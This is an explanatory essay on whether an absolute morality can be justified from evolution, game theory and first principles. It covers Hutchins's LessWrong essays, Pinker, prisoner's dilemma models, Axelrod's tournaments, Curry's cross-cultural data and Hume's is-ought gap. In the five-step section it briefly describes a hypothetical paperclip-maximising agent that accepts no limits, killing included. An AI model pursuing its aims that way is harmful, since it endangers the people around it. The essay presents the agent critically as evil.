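# Whether an Absolute Morality Can Be Justified from Evolution, Game Theory and First Principles

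## What would it mean to justify an absolute morality?

An absolute morality is a set of moral requirements that hold for every agent (anyone or anything that has aims and acts on them), whatever that agent wants and whatever anyone believes. Religious traditions have usually grounded such requirements in the will of a god, and many philosophers have grounded them in intuition, the strong sense that some acts are simply wrong. Some philosophers, scientists and essayists think they can justify an absolute morality without either. They use evolution to explain what morality is for, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out which rules serve that purpose. They then argue that a principle of reason makes those rules binding on everyone.

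DeLesley Hutchins makes an unusually explicit attempt to justify an absolute morality in a three-part essay on LessWrong, the main web forum of the rationalist community, whose members are interested in how to reason well. *Morality as Cooperation Part II* (Hutchins, 2024) sets out to derive "universal moral values from first principles", by reasoning that any intelligent agent could follow. Hutchins hoped that people and AI systems could live together under the resulting code, but his premises concern agents of any kind.

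The essay's first part argues that the moral rules of human societies serve cooperation. The second part starts from five assumptions, none of which labels any conduct right or wrong. First, agents interact and can negotiate. Second, each agent selfishly pursues its own objectives. Third, each can cooperate or can defect, which means gaining at others' expense, as a thief does. Fourth, agents who keep cooperating do better over time than those who don't, and what they gain (money, power, protection from harm) is useful for almost any objective. Fifth, each agent may adopt a "moral code", a set of limits on what it will do in pursuit of its aims, so a profit-seeking trader and a conservationist can keep the same code while wanting very different things.

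Hutchins then has his agents judge conduct in stages. An agent first considers its own interest, so killing a competitor is good for it and killing a trading partner is bad. It then generalises to kinds of act and finds that murder within a cooperating group is usually bad because it disrupts cooperation. Finally, it asks what would happen if everyone could act that way. Hutchins takes this test from Immanuel Kant and says it turns "good for me" into "good for the group". He expects the process to produce familiar principles: liberty to pursue private aims, bans on harm and theft, honesty, punishment of free riders, and respect for authority. The agents negotiate the details, and simulations can test rival codes against each other.

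*Morality as Cooperation Part III* lists seven ways the scheme could fail, including an agent strong enough to take what it wants and a group that splits into rival tribes. The last concerns the "moral sphere", the set of beings whose interests count. Hutchins wants that sphere to be as large as is practical, but he concedes that he has no clear reason for this from first principles alone.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar but shorter case in "The Moral Instinct", an essay for The New York Times (2008). He names two features of reality that point "any rational, self-preserving social agent in a moral direction". First, many situations are nonzero-sum, so two people do better if both act unselfishly than if both act selfishly. Second, someone who asks others to respect his interests cannot expect them to listen if his only argument is that the interests are his. The blog post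 *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) describes contractualism, an older idea related to both arguments, as deriving morality from an agreement that even selfish agents would sign.

### Four meanings of "absolute"

People who call morality absolute may be making any of four claims, and an argument can establish one without establishing the others.

People who call morality absolute may mean that it is the same for everyone. If slavery is wrong in modern Boston, it was wrong in ancient Athens too. Relativists deny this. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association issued a statement that moral values are relative to cultures (*Moral Relativism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

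They may also mean that morality is independent of opinion. If every country agreed to drive on the right, the rule would be the same for everyone, but it would still be a convention that people could change. Kagan similarly points out in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that even if all actual societies accepted the same moral code, that could be an accident. A moral truth independent of opinion would resemble a truth of arithmetic. Slavery would be wrong even if every living person, slaves included, approved of it. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true in this way. Pinker describes the worry that the wrongness of genocide may be like the foulness of carrion. Carrion smells foul and fruit tastes good to us because of how our nervous system evolved, and these reactions could be reversed in a different species. If the wrongness of genocide depends on us in the same way, realism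 is false.

A further claim is that morality binds people regardless of what they want. "You ought to leave by six" is true of a woman who wants to catch the 6:30 train, but stops being true if she decides to stay the night. Philosophers call this a hypothetical ought, because it applies only to people with a certain aim. A categorical ought applies whatever a person's aims are. A man who enjoys tormenting his dog ought to stop, even if he will never face any consequences. Pinker calls the two kinds "If-Thens" and "Thou-Shalts", and his own claim extends only to "at least a few If-Thens". Being independent of people's aims is easily confused with being independent of their opinions. Smoking shortens lives whatever smokers believe, but that fact gives a reason to quit only to those who want to live longer.

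Lastly, "absolute" can mean without exceptions. An exceptionless ban on lying forbids lying even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and textbooks often reserve the term "moral absolutism" for rules of this sort. But a rule with an exception, such as "Do not kill, except in self-defence", could still hold for every agent regardless of wishes and beliefs. Hutchins's code also has exceptions, since it lets the group take any necessary action against an agent that threatens it. The kind of absolute morality that he and others seek must be universal, independent of opinion and categorical, but it can have exceptions.

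### Explaining a belief and justifying it

A schoolgirl believes that seven times eight is fifty-six because her teacher drilled it into her. That explains her belief, but its justification is that seven rows of eight counters contain fifty-six counters. A belief can have an explanation without a justification, since a confused teacher could have drilled fifty-four into her just as well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates two senses of the word "morality". In the empirical sense, it refers to things people do and feel, such as making moral judgements, feeling guilt and resenting cheats. Scientists can study how these arose. In the normative sense, it refers to how people ought to live, which no survey of their judgements can settle. For instance, many people believe that they owe more to their family than to strangers. A biologist may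 trace this belief to an evolved tendency to favour kin, and could be right about its origin whether or not people really do owe more to their family. The entry warns that there are "no simple or straightforward moves" from the scientific project to the philosophical ones.

Theorists also use game theory both to explain why a norm exists and lasts and to try to justify norms, for example by showing that rational people would agree to them. Anyone who argues from evolution or game theory to a conclusion about what people ought to do needs a bridge premise linking the facts to that conclusion. David Hume is the philosopher most associated with doubting that facts alone can supply this premise.

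### The prisoner's dilemma

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit imagined two soldiers, each manning a mortar in the path of an enemy advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives her example numerical payoffs. Each soldier must stay or flee without seeing what the other does. If both stay, they halt the enemy but will almost surely be injured. If both flee, the enemy takes the mountain pass and captures them. If only one flees, he gets away safely while the other dies holding the position.

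| | Soldier 2 stays | Soldier 2 flees |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Soldier 1 flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are payoffs, with Soldier 1's first. A payoff represents how highly a player ranks an outcome, considering everything he cares about. A soldier who would rather be injured beside his comrade than escape without him has different payoffs, and so is playing a different game.

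If Soldier 2 stays, Soldier 1 gets 2 by staying and 3 by fleeing. If Soldier 2 flees, Soldier 1 gets 0 by staying and 1 by fleeing. Soldier 1 does better by fleeing in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to Soldier 2. So both flee and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had stayed. Any game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma, in which staying corresponds to cooperating and fleeing to defecting.

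Both soldiers fleeing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and here both players would do better if both stayed. Promising each other to stay would not help much, because each would gain by breaking the promise. Ullmann-Margalit thought that moral norms solve this problem. Soldiers committed to keeping promises, and to punishing those who break them, would stay at their mortars as if chained to them. David Gauthier later argued that it can be rational to keep such a commitment even when breaking it would benefit them more.

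Most dealings between people are repeated. Two farmers, for example, may be able to help each other at every harvest, with the same payoffs as the soldiers. After each round, they play another with probability *q*. If both cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good, each earns 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *q*). A farmer who defects at the outset gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Cooperating does at least as well whenever *q* is one half or more. At *q* = 0.9, the totals are 20 for cooperating and 12 for defecting. At *q* = 0.25, they are about 2.7 and 3.3, so defecting does better. Lasting cooperation can therefore be a Nash equilibrium when another round is likely enough. Lasting defection is also a Nash equilibrium, because a farmer who helps a neighbour who never helps back gets 0 instead of 1.

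Nothing so far concerns evolution. To apply the same table to biology, let the payoffs stand for numbers of offspring, and let each individual inherit its strategy without thinking about it. (For cultural change, read imitators for offspring.) The biologist John Maynard Smith asked which strategies could hold their ground in such a population. Write E(A, B) for what strategy A earns against strategy B. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives his definition, A is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy B, one of two conditions holds:

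- E(A, A) > E(B, A), or
- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B).

Strategy A meets this condition if a few newcomers playing B score lower against the established A-players than the A-players score against each other. If those scores are equal, A still meets the condition if B-players score lower against each other than A-players score against them. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection meets the condition because a defector earns 1 against a defector, while a cooperator earns 0. Cooperation does not, because a defector earns 3 against a cooperator, while another cooperator earns only 2.

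The second condition deals with ties. If an unconditional helper joins the farmers who help until someone defects, nobody ever defects, so everyone earns the same in every pairing and neither condition holds. The retaliating strategy is therefore not evolutionarily stable, even though it is a Nash equilibrium with itself when *q* is large enough. Unconditional helpers can multiply by chance, and once there are enough of them, a defector can exploit them.

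Evolutionary stability is a test that a strategy passes or fails, while the replicator dynamics describe how a population changes over time, on the assumption that strategies earning more than the average become more common. Suppose a share *p* of a large population cooperates, and individuals meet at random for a single round. A cooperator earns 2*p* on average. A defector earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, which is always 1 more. The average over the whole population is 1 + *p*. If each strategy's share grows in proportion to its earnings, and nothing else affects reproduction, the share of cooperators in the next generation is 2*p*²/(1 + *p*). A population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators has 85 per cent after one generation, 56 per cent after four, and fewer than 2 per cent after eight. Selection favours the higher earners in every generation, yet nearly everyone ends up poorer,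 as the average payoff falls from 1.9 to just over 1.

### The argument in five steps

In these terms, the argument from evolution, game theory and reason has five steps. Hutchins and Pinker between them supply most of it, though neither lays it out in quite this form.

1. Moral norms evolved because they solve cooperation problems.
2. Cooperation pays, so rational agents have reason to follow rules that sustain it.
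3. Game theory shows which rules those are.
4. A principle of reason extends the rules to everyone.
5. So the rules bind every rational agent.

Step 1 explains morality in the empirical sense. It draws on morality-as-cooperation, the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. Curry (2021), in *Moral molecules*, calls morality "a collection of rules for promoting cooperation". The step does not need morality to be absolute in any of the four senses. Even if every society praised the same cooperative conduct, that would be a fact about what people accept. The step provides a description of what moral rules are for, which the later steps can use to assess candidate rules.

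Step 2 requires only a weak kind of independence from opinion. Two farmers who help each other get 2 apiece instead of 1, whatever their culture tells them about helping, which is why Pinker says that such payoffs are "in the nature of things". The ought in this step is hypothetical because it applies to agents who want what cooperation brings. Hutchins makes this condition as easy to meet as he can by choosing benefits that serve almost any aim, but his argument still gives an agent with no use for them no reason to cooperate.

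Step 3 requires rules that are independent of opinion and the same for everyone, so the structure of the game has to determine a single set. If it allowed several, two societies could each solve their cooperation problems and still disagree about right and wrong, and the difference would come from custom. Hutchins expects agents to converge on a core of rules, such as protection from harm, and to bargain over the rest.

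Step 4 is about whether the rules are the same for everyone, both in whom they bind and in whom they protect. A pirate crew can have strict rules that bind every pirate and protect nobody outside the crew. Some version of universalisability is supposed to extend the rules beyond the crew. This is the test of whether everyone could act on a rule, or whether one could accept everyone's doing so. Kant gave the test its best-known form. Pinker's version is that perspectives must be interchangeable. Hutchins asks what would happen if all members of the group acted alike, so he needs to know who the members are.

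In step 5 the ought has to become categorical. Hutchins describes an agent that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and accepts no limits on how it does so, killing included. He calls it evil and gives two kinds of reason for it to change. The first is that the other agents will band together to eliminate it, so it would be prudent to adopt a better code. The second is that a code that permits killing and subjugating others is, he says, logically inconsistent, because it fails the test of universalisability. The threat of retaliation no longer gives the agent a reason to change once it is strong enough to ignore everyone else. The charge of inconsistency, if sound, applies however strong the agent is and whatever it wants, and step 5 depends on a reason of that kind.

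## How much of morality does evolution explain?

According to step 1, moral norms evolved because they solve cooperation problems. This can only be true if evolution favours cooperation, but selection nearly eliminates cooperators when individuals meet at random for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Biologists have found several mechanisms that allow cooperation to evolve, all of which make its benefits go to cooperators more often than they would by chance.

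### How helping can pay

Helping relatives is the simplest case. Suppose a rare gene leads an animal to help its full sibling, so that the helper has 1 fewer offspring and the sibling has 3 more. The sibling has a one-in-two chance of having inherited the same gene. On average, the gene loses 1 offspring through the helper and gains 1.5 through the sibling, so it spreads. The biologist William Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the number of offspring the recipient gains and *c* is the number the helper loses. For first cousins *r* is 1/8, so the same act gains the gene only 0.375 offspring and selection works against it. An animal can follow Hamilton's rule without knowing who its relatives are by helping whoever it grew up with, since those are usually its siblings.

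Unrelated individuals can gain by helping those who help them back, as the two farmers do when they are likely enough to harvest together again. Biologists call this direct reciprocity.

Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. Suppose a woman gives up 1 unit of benefit to help a stranger she will never meet again. If someone hears of it and therefore gives her help worth 3 units, she gains 2 overall. Helping benefits her on average when the chance of such a reward is above one in three, and that chance is highest where people watch each other and gossip.

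People can also choose their partners. With the soldiers' payoffs, cooperators who pair with each other get 2 each, leaving defectors to get 1 each with other defectors. A defector can then gain by becoming someone others would choose. Nobody has to make a sacrifice to punish a cheat, because leaving is enough. But cooperators must be able to recognise each other and have somewhere else to go.

Competition between groups can make cooperation more common overall even when defectors have more offspring than cooperators within each group. Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 90 cooperators and the other with 10. In the first group, cooperators average 1.8 offspring and defectors 2.8. In the second, cooperators average 0.2 and defectors 1.2. The cooperators' share falls in both groups, from 90 to 85 per cent and from 10 to 2 per cent. But the first group has 190 offspring and the second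 only 110, so cooperators rise from 50 to 55 per cent of the whole population. The gain lasts only if the groups stay different, since defectors eventually take over any isolated group. Some theorists think culture keeps groups different, because newcomers adopt local norms and failing groups copy successful ones. Competition between groups can also favour hostility to outsiders.

### Axelrod's tournaments

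In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament to find out which strategy for direct reciprocity works best. He invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, received 14, and had them all play each other in matches of 200 rounds. The highest total score went to tit-for-tat, a very short program by the mathematician and psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries, in which nobody knew how long a match would last, and tit-for-tat won again.

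Tit-for-tat won without ever outscoring an opponent in a match. With the soldiers' payoffs, it earns 199 over 200 rounds against a program that always defects, while the defector earns 202. But two tit-for-tat players earn 400 each, and so does any pair of programs that never defect first. Tit-for-tat lost narrowly to the exploiters and scored far more with everyone else, while the exploiters did badly against each other. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) lists the qualities that people came to think essential. A good strategy is "nice" (it never defects first), it retaliates, it forgives, and it is clear enough for others to predict. Clarity helps because a player who recognises tit-for-tat can do no better over a long match than cooperate with it.

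Later researchers changed the field of entrants and got different winners. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times because some of them act at random. Tit-for-tat never won. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from the first tournament and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the measure of success. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reproduced Axelrod's result using the surviving Fortran programs, but also found that his entrants suited tit-for-tat unusually well. Tit-for-tat is hard to beat as long as the original programs make up most of the field.

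*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* points out that tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. Until then, each averages a payoff of 1.5 per round instead of 2. A more forgiving player would not have retaliated against the first defection.

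The reproduced tournament does support Axelrod's broader finding that successful players tend to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive. That is enough for Step 1. The tournaments don't establish exact moral rules, because the best strategy depends on who else is playing.

### Which reputations sustain cooperation

In models of reputation, people judge each other as well as act, which brings the models closer to morality. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) is the most complete survey so far. It defines a moral system as a strategy plus a norm. The strategy determines whether a player cooperates, given the player's own reputation (good or bad) and the partner's, which makes four situations and 16 possible strategies. The norm determines whether an observer then calls the player good or bad, given both reputations and both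 actions, which makes 16 situations and 65,536 possible norms. Combining every strategy with every norm gives 1,048,576 moral systems.

Peña and colleagues scored them all on two measures. The cooperation index is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the population cooperates once reputations have settled. The stability index is the share of possible payoffs at which no other strategy can invade, averaged over three kinds of game: prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts (where each player does best by matching the other) and snowdrift games (where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate). The main runs assumed a 2 per cent error rate in acting and in judging.

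A cluster of 1,024 systems scored high on both measures, with a clear gap in stability between them and the rest. In all of them, players in good standing cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. They also share what Peña and colleagues call a consistent norm, under which a player whose partner follows the strategy is judged good for following it too and bad for deviating. This norm works because it directs help to players who follow the strategy. Under a laxer norm, some players who deviate also get a good reputation, and so receive help.

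As errors become very rare, only 256 of these systems remain stable in every game. All of them use a strategy called the contrite discriminator, in which a player in bad standing always cooperates to make amends. Suppose two players in bad standing meet. With the soldiers' payoffs, contrite players earn 2 each, regain good standing at once and earn 2 again in the next round. A player who defects instead earns 3, but must then accept 0 to regain good standing, for a total of 3 instead of 4.

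This is good evidence that shared standards of judgement can hold cooperation together. It is weaker evidence about where the standards come from, because the stability test lets new strategies invade but keeps the norm fixed. The model also assumes that everyone agrees about everyone's reputation. Swapping the words "good" and "bad" throughout a system leaves everyone's behaviour the same, so a good reputation is only a mark that others use to decide whom to help. The norms that keep cooperation stable in every game also condemn a person in good standing for helping someone in bad standing, which would surprise many moralists.

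### Seven kinds of cooperation

Many moral rules have little to do with exchanging favours. Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality-as-cooperation covers more of them by starting from several cooperation problems instead of one. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) argues that there are at least seven such problems, each with its own solution, and that people regard each solution as morally good. The last column of the table gives the share of 60 societies in which the study found evidence of that approval.

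| Problem | Model | What people approve of | Societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Kin selection | Family values | 78% |
| Acting together for a shared gain | Coordination game | Group loyalty | 73% |
| Exchanging favours | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Reciprocity | 72% |
| Settling a conflict by showing strength | Hawk–dove game | Bravery | 53% |
| Settling a conflict by giving way | Hawk–dove game | Respect for superiors | 58% |
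| Dividing a disputed resource | Bargaining problem | Fairness | 15% |
| Deciding who keeps a thing | Hawk–dove game with an owner | Property rights | 90% |

In a coordination game, the players gain by matching their actions, as when a hunting party has to agree on a meeting place. In the hawk–dove game, two animals want the same thing, and the harm from a fight would outweigh the value of winning it. Both do better if they use some visible sign to settle who backs down, such as which is stronger or which got there first. Curry therefore counts bravery, deference and respect for property as forms of cooperation, although two rivals who avoid a fight are not helping each other in the ordinary sense.

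To test the theory, Curry and colleagues searched the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' reports, for passages on ethics and norms in a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material and a trained observer who had lived there for more than a year. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven kinds of conduct as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had judged relevant. The third coder's codes matched theirs moderately well overall but poorly on fairness, where the third coder had counted sharing of any kind. The three discussed their differences until they agreed.

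Curry and colleagues found 962 moral verdicts on the seven kinds of conduct in 761 paragraphs, and all but one were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance. The average society showed approval of 4.4 of the seven. The researchers suspect that approval of the others is often missing because the record is incomplete, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed approval of more of the seven.

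This is a real problem for any relativist who expects to find societies that despise courage or family loyalty. But 961 to 1 overstates the evidence. The coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, but those phrases were the anthropologists' own English wording and already imply approval. The count also leaves out disagreement about content. Nearly every society respected property, but they differed over who could own what, and some allowed slavery.

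Alfano, Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies, including the original 60, in *Moral universals* (2024). They compiled lists of words for each of the seven values and had a computer count those words in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics. After they calibrated the method against the earlier hand-coding, it detected six of the seven values in most societies, from 74 per cent for reciprocity to 90 per cent for group loyalty. Fairness was again the exception, at 47 per cent.

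Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that counting words is a crude method. It gives the same score to a passage that praises helping one's family and one that condemns it. In the hand-coded paragraphs, it correctly flagged 110 that concerned family values but wrongly flagged 469 others. Hand-coding found fairness in 15 per cent of the 60 societies, while word-counting found it in 58 per cent. Alfano and colleagues reply that the errors should be about as common in the new societies as in the old, so the true figures are probably similar too. That is reasonable, but it makes the larger study depend on the smaller one, which provides the only evidence about approval.

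Alfano and colleagues read some of the passages themselves and found apparent counter-examples. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal. They interpret such cases as one cooperative value overriding another, such as courage overriding respect for property. This interpretation is harder to apply to the !Kung of southern Africa, who according to their ethnographer attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of aggressive bravery.

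### Rules that do not seem to be about cooperation

Even perfect agreement about the seven values would not show that morality consists of them. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that one would also have to show that people do not moralise other things. The study did not test this. Of the 3,460 paragraphs, 2,699 contained no verdict on the seven kinds of conduct, and nobody counted the moral rules in those.

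Purity rules are the obvious candidates for morality that cooperation doesn't explain. Bloom mentions rules about corpses and sex, and says it is "hardly plausible" that people outraged by bestiality are objecting to a bad cooperator. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add the Hindu ban on killing cows, which they say has left people starving. They also cite the ban on selling one's own kidney, which prevents a trade that both sides want.

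Curry and colleagues argue that people moralise disgust only when doing so helps solve a cooperation problem. On their account, corpses spread disease to others, infidelity breaks a contract, and a taboo on killing cows might express kinship with the animal, group identity, gratitude or status. Any of these could be right, but when one taboo has four possible explanations, it is hard to think of a rule that the theory could not explain. They are more specific about harm, arguing that people condemn hitting when it is uncooperative and approve of it as punishment or self-defence.

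A different worry is that the theory makes obedience to superiors as much a moral value as fairness, because a weaker party that gives way avoids a damaging fight. This fits rather badly with the history given by the economist Herbert Gintis, who welcomes the study. He argues that once early humans had lethal weapons, any man could kill any other, even in his sleep, so strong individuals could no longer rule by force, and groups kept their leaders weak and made them persuade. If Gintis is right, resistance to dominance is at least as old a part of human morality as deference. Curry and colleagues also expect the theory to explain attitudes to "unclean" castes and honour killings. This is a strength in an explanation of what people have approved of, but it is awkward for the five-step argument, because it means that cooperation underlies practices that most of the argument's defenders would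 condemn.

Another weakness of the data is that neighbouring societies borrow from each other, so the 60 societies are not independent tests. The standard sample reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Gods are watching and so what?* lists other common faults in studies of coded ethnographies, including missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. A search for seven values chosen in advance would also miss any others. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether general theories of morality cover all the moral concerns of non-Western societies, and proposes deriving the categories from lists of taboos instead.

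### From an aversion to a rule for everyone

Cofnas (2020) argues in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* that even if evolution gave people an inclination to behave in some way, a moral rule about that behaviour still needs an explanation. His main example is the ban on incest between siblings. The anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people evolved a sexual aversion to those they grew up with, because inbreeding harms offspring. Some evidence for the aversion comes from Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. These marriages produced fewer children and more divorces. Many biologists think that the taboo simply expresses the aversion.

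Cofnas argues that the aversion to incest differs from the taboo against it in two ways. The philosopher Bernard Williams noticed that people feel the aversion toward those they grew up with, while the taboo covers siblings even if they were raised apart. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf noticed that the aversion concerns only one's own conduct, but the taboo applies to everyone's. A man who feels no desire for his sister has no obvious reason to object if his neighbour commits incest. One suggestion is that disgust at the thought leads him to condemn it, but Cofnas finds little evidence that disgust makes people condemn acts they would otherwise think harmless.

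The same gaps appear in family duty. Kin selection would lead a mother to favour her own children. If that instinct shaped what she wanted from others, she would want them to favour her children too. The moral rule is instead that all parents should put their own children first. Many societies also have rules against nepotism, so a strong common desire can lead to a rule that restrains it.

Cofnas has a point that finding an instinct that resembles a norm is not enough to explain the norm. His argument is weaker where people's conduct affects everyone. In the reputation models, all the players are affected by whether cheats get a bad name, so they have a reason to care how third parties behave. His own explanation of norms also fits a version of step 1. He thinks that from early on, majority coalitions in human bands imposed rules on everyone to protect their common interests. On that view,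 many norms exist because they serve cooperation, but people saw the problem and enforced a solution, and natural selection mostly supplied the desires they started from. Curry's theory allows for this, since it includes cultural solutions as well as biological ones.

### Do the models leave out moral judgement?

Bees sacrifice themselves for the hive, but nobody thinks they have a morality. Several philosophers have argued that evolutionary game theory explains only what humans share with bees. In *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, Volkov (2026) collects their objections and tries to answer them.

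In 2000, the philosopher Justin D'Arms objected that models like Brian Skyrms's, in which a population comes to divide a cake evenly, leave out guilt. People in these models stop making greedy demands because such demands get them less cake, and D'Arms observed that noticing the loss would be enough to stop them. If the models were complete, guilt would be superfluous, yet people do feel guilty, and real norms depend on it. Philip Kitcher similarly complained that the models omit a whole set of moral concepts and attitudes, including the special way people regard wrongdoers.

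J. McKenzie Alexander went further, although he had built many such models himself. He argued in 2007 that a strategy can always be read as mere behaviour, whatever the modeller calls it. A model with a strategy named "punish" shows how agents might come to act as if they were punishing, but "we want an account of why people really punish." Volkov illustrates this by imagining people who recite their strategy every morning, including a rule to punish unfair sharing, and follow it only because it benefits them. The models would fit these people perfectly even though they would have no morality.

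Making the agents more lifelike does not automatically meet this objection. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a band of hunter-gatherers, using language models to make each agent's decisions and giving the agents memory, communication and reasoning. Over 20 runs, the selfish agents did badly, while agents who cared about everyone, or about those who cared in return, survived most reliably. But Zhou and colleagues told each agent which moral outlook to have, and children inherited their parents' outlook unchanged. The simulation can show which outlooks last, but it assumes the moral outlooks that D'Arms and Alexander want explained.

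Volkov replies that the critics have never specified what is missing. He proposes to fill the gap with emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. As psychologists often do, he treats emotions as mechanisms that produce a tendency to act in response to a kind of situation. Anger, for instance, is a response to unfair treatment that produces an urge to correct the offender. Researchers can model such a mechanism and test whether it spreads.

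In Volkov's example, 200 agents on a network play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 10,000 rounds. The payoffs are those of the two soldiers with 1 added to each. Some agents are capable of anger. When someone defects against them, they suffer an extra loss, and they may harm the offender in return, at some loss to themselves, and get satisfaction from it. The others play for the ordinary payoffs. Agents often change their strategy and less often their type, copying whichever does better nearby. With some settings, cooperators of both types survived together. With others, agents capable of anger survived, but some of them kept defecting. Volkov counts a population whose members are all capable of anger as fully moral, including the defectors, because his emotionist definition judges morality by people's motives rather than their actions.

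This works better as a reply to Alexander's claim that no such model is possible than as an explanation of how anger evolved. Volkov calls the sketch "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger. The payoffs are also a problem. In one of his settings, a victim who punishes loses 1 from the hurt and 0.5 from punishing but gains 2 in satisfaction, and so ends up better off than a victim who feels nothing. If those totals decide which type spreads, as his description suggests, then anger succeeds partly because revenge feels good, even though natural selection depends on offspring and satisfaction adds none.

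Guilt and blame also involve a judgement that someone did wrong, whereas an urge to retaliate can occur without one. Volkov admits that a person may remember a wrong from twenty years ago and feel nothing, although that person can still judge that it was wrong. Bloom asks why, on Curry's theory, people regard cooperation as a duty rather than simply liking it, as they like ice cream. Curry and colleagues answer that moral demands feel objective because some things promote cooperation whether people like it or not, and because other people impose those demands. That may well explain why obligations feel as if they come from outside, but it does not establish whether anyone is really obliged to cooperate, and no evolutionary model has yet addressed that question.

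## Can an "ought" be derived from facts about evolution?

Suppose step 1 is true, and moral norms evolved because they solve cooperation problems. A woman who learns this can explain why her neighbours praise honesty and why she feels guilty when she lies. She may still wonder whether she ought to tell the truth. Writers who try to answer her from the facts of evolution face two old objections, one from David Hume and one from G. E. Moore. People often treat them as a single objection called "the naturalistic fallacy", but Hume's is about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and Moore's is about what "good" means.

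### Hume's gap

Hume noticed in 1739 that writers on morality would reason for a while about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". He said that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should explain how they deduced it from statements so unlike it. Later philosophers hardened his request into a law, that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. (Premises entail a conclusion if it cannot be false when they are all true.)

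In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior found a counterexample to the law in this simple form. *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden 2025), a review of a book by Gillian Russell, illustrates it with the statement that either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. If this counts as a moral statement, the law fails because the statement follows from the fact that tea is a common drink in England, since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is true. If it doesn't count as moral, the law still fails, because the statement and another non-moral one, that tea is not a common drink in England, together entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral statement.

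One reply to Prior's dilemma is that the "or" statement is neither moral nor non-moral. Brown points out in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that the dilemma assumes every statement is one or the other. But many ordinary principles have the same logical form as the "or" statement. "If he promised, he ought to pay" is equivalent to "Either he didn't promise or he ought to pay". If Hume's law puts all statements of this form in a third category, it no longer covers these principles.

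Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, repairs the law by asking what would happen to a statement if the facts stayed the same and only the moral standards changed. "Tea-drinking is common in England" would stay true, but "Everyone ought to keep promises" could become false. Russell calls a statement normative if some change of standards alone could turn it from true to false, and she applies the same test to a set of premises taken together. She proves that non-normative premises cannot entail a normative conclusion unless the truth of the premises guarantees that no change of standards could make the conclusion false.

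Suppose the premises are true, and some change of standards would make the conclusion false. The premises are non-normative, so they would stay true after the change. The conclusion would then be false while the premises were true, so the premises do not entail it.

Prior's first argument falls under the exception. If tea-drinking is common, the "or" statement is true under any standards, so it doesn't require anyone to do anything. The premises of his second argument are normative when taken together. If tea-drinking is rare, the "or" statement can be true only under standards that condemn New Zealanders.

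Russell's exception also covers cases where a fact rules out a duty. Many philosophers hold that a person ought to do something only if she can do it. If so, the fact that a bystander cannot swim to a drowning man entails that she has no duty to do so. Biology could in principle rule out a supposed duty by showing that human beings are incapable of performing it, but not by showing that they are reluctant. Under the exception, facts can create a duty only to do what is bound to happen anyway.

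None of this implies that moral claims merely express feelings. Russell proves similar barriers elsewhere, such as one between the past and the future, and Pigden observes that nobody concludes that statements about the future can't be true. Past sunrises are excellent evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow, although they don't entail it. The forum post *In defense of the gap* suggests that moral realists may have to argue similarly, by inference to the best explanation. The other option is to add a bridge premise, such as "people ought to do whatever sustains cooperation". The argument is then valid, and the remaining dispute is whether the premise is true.

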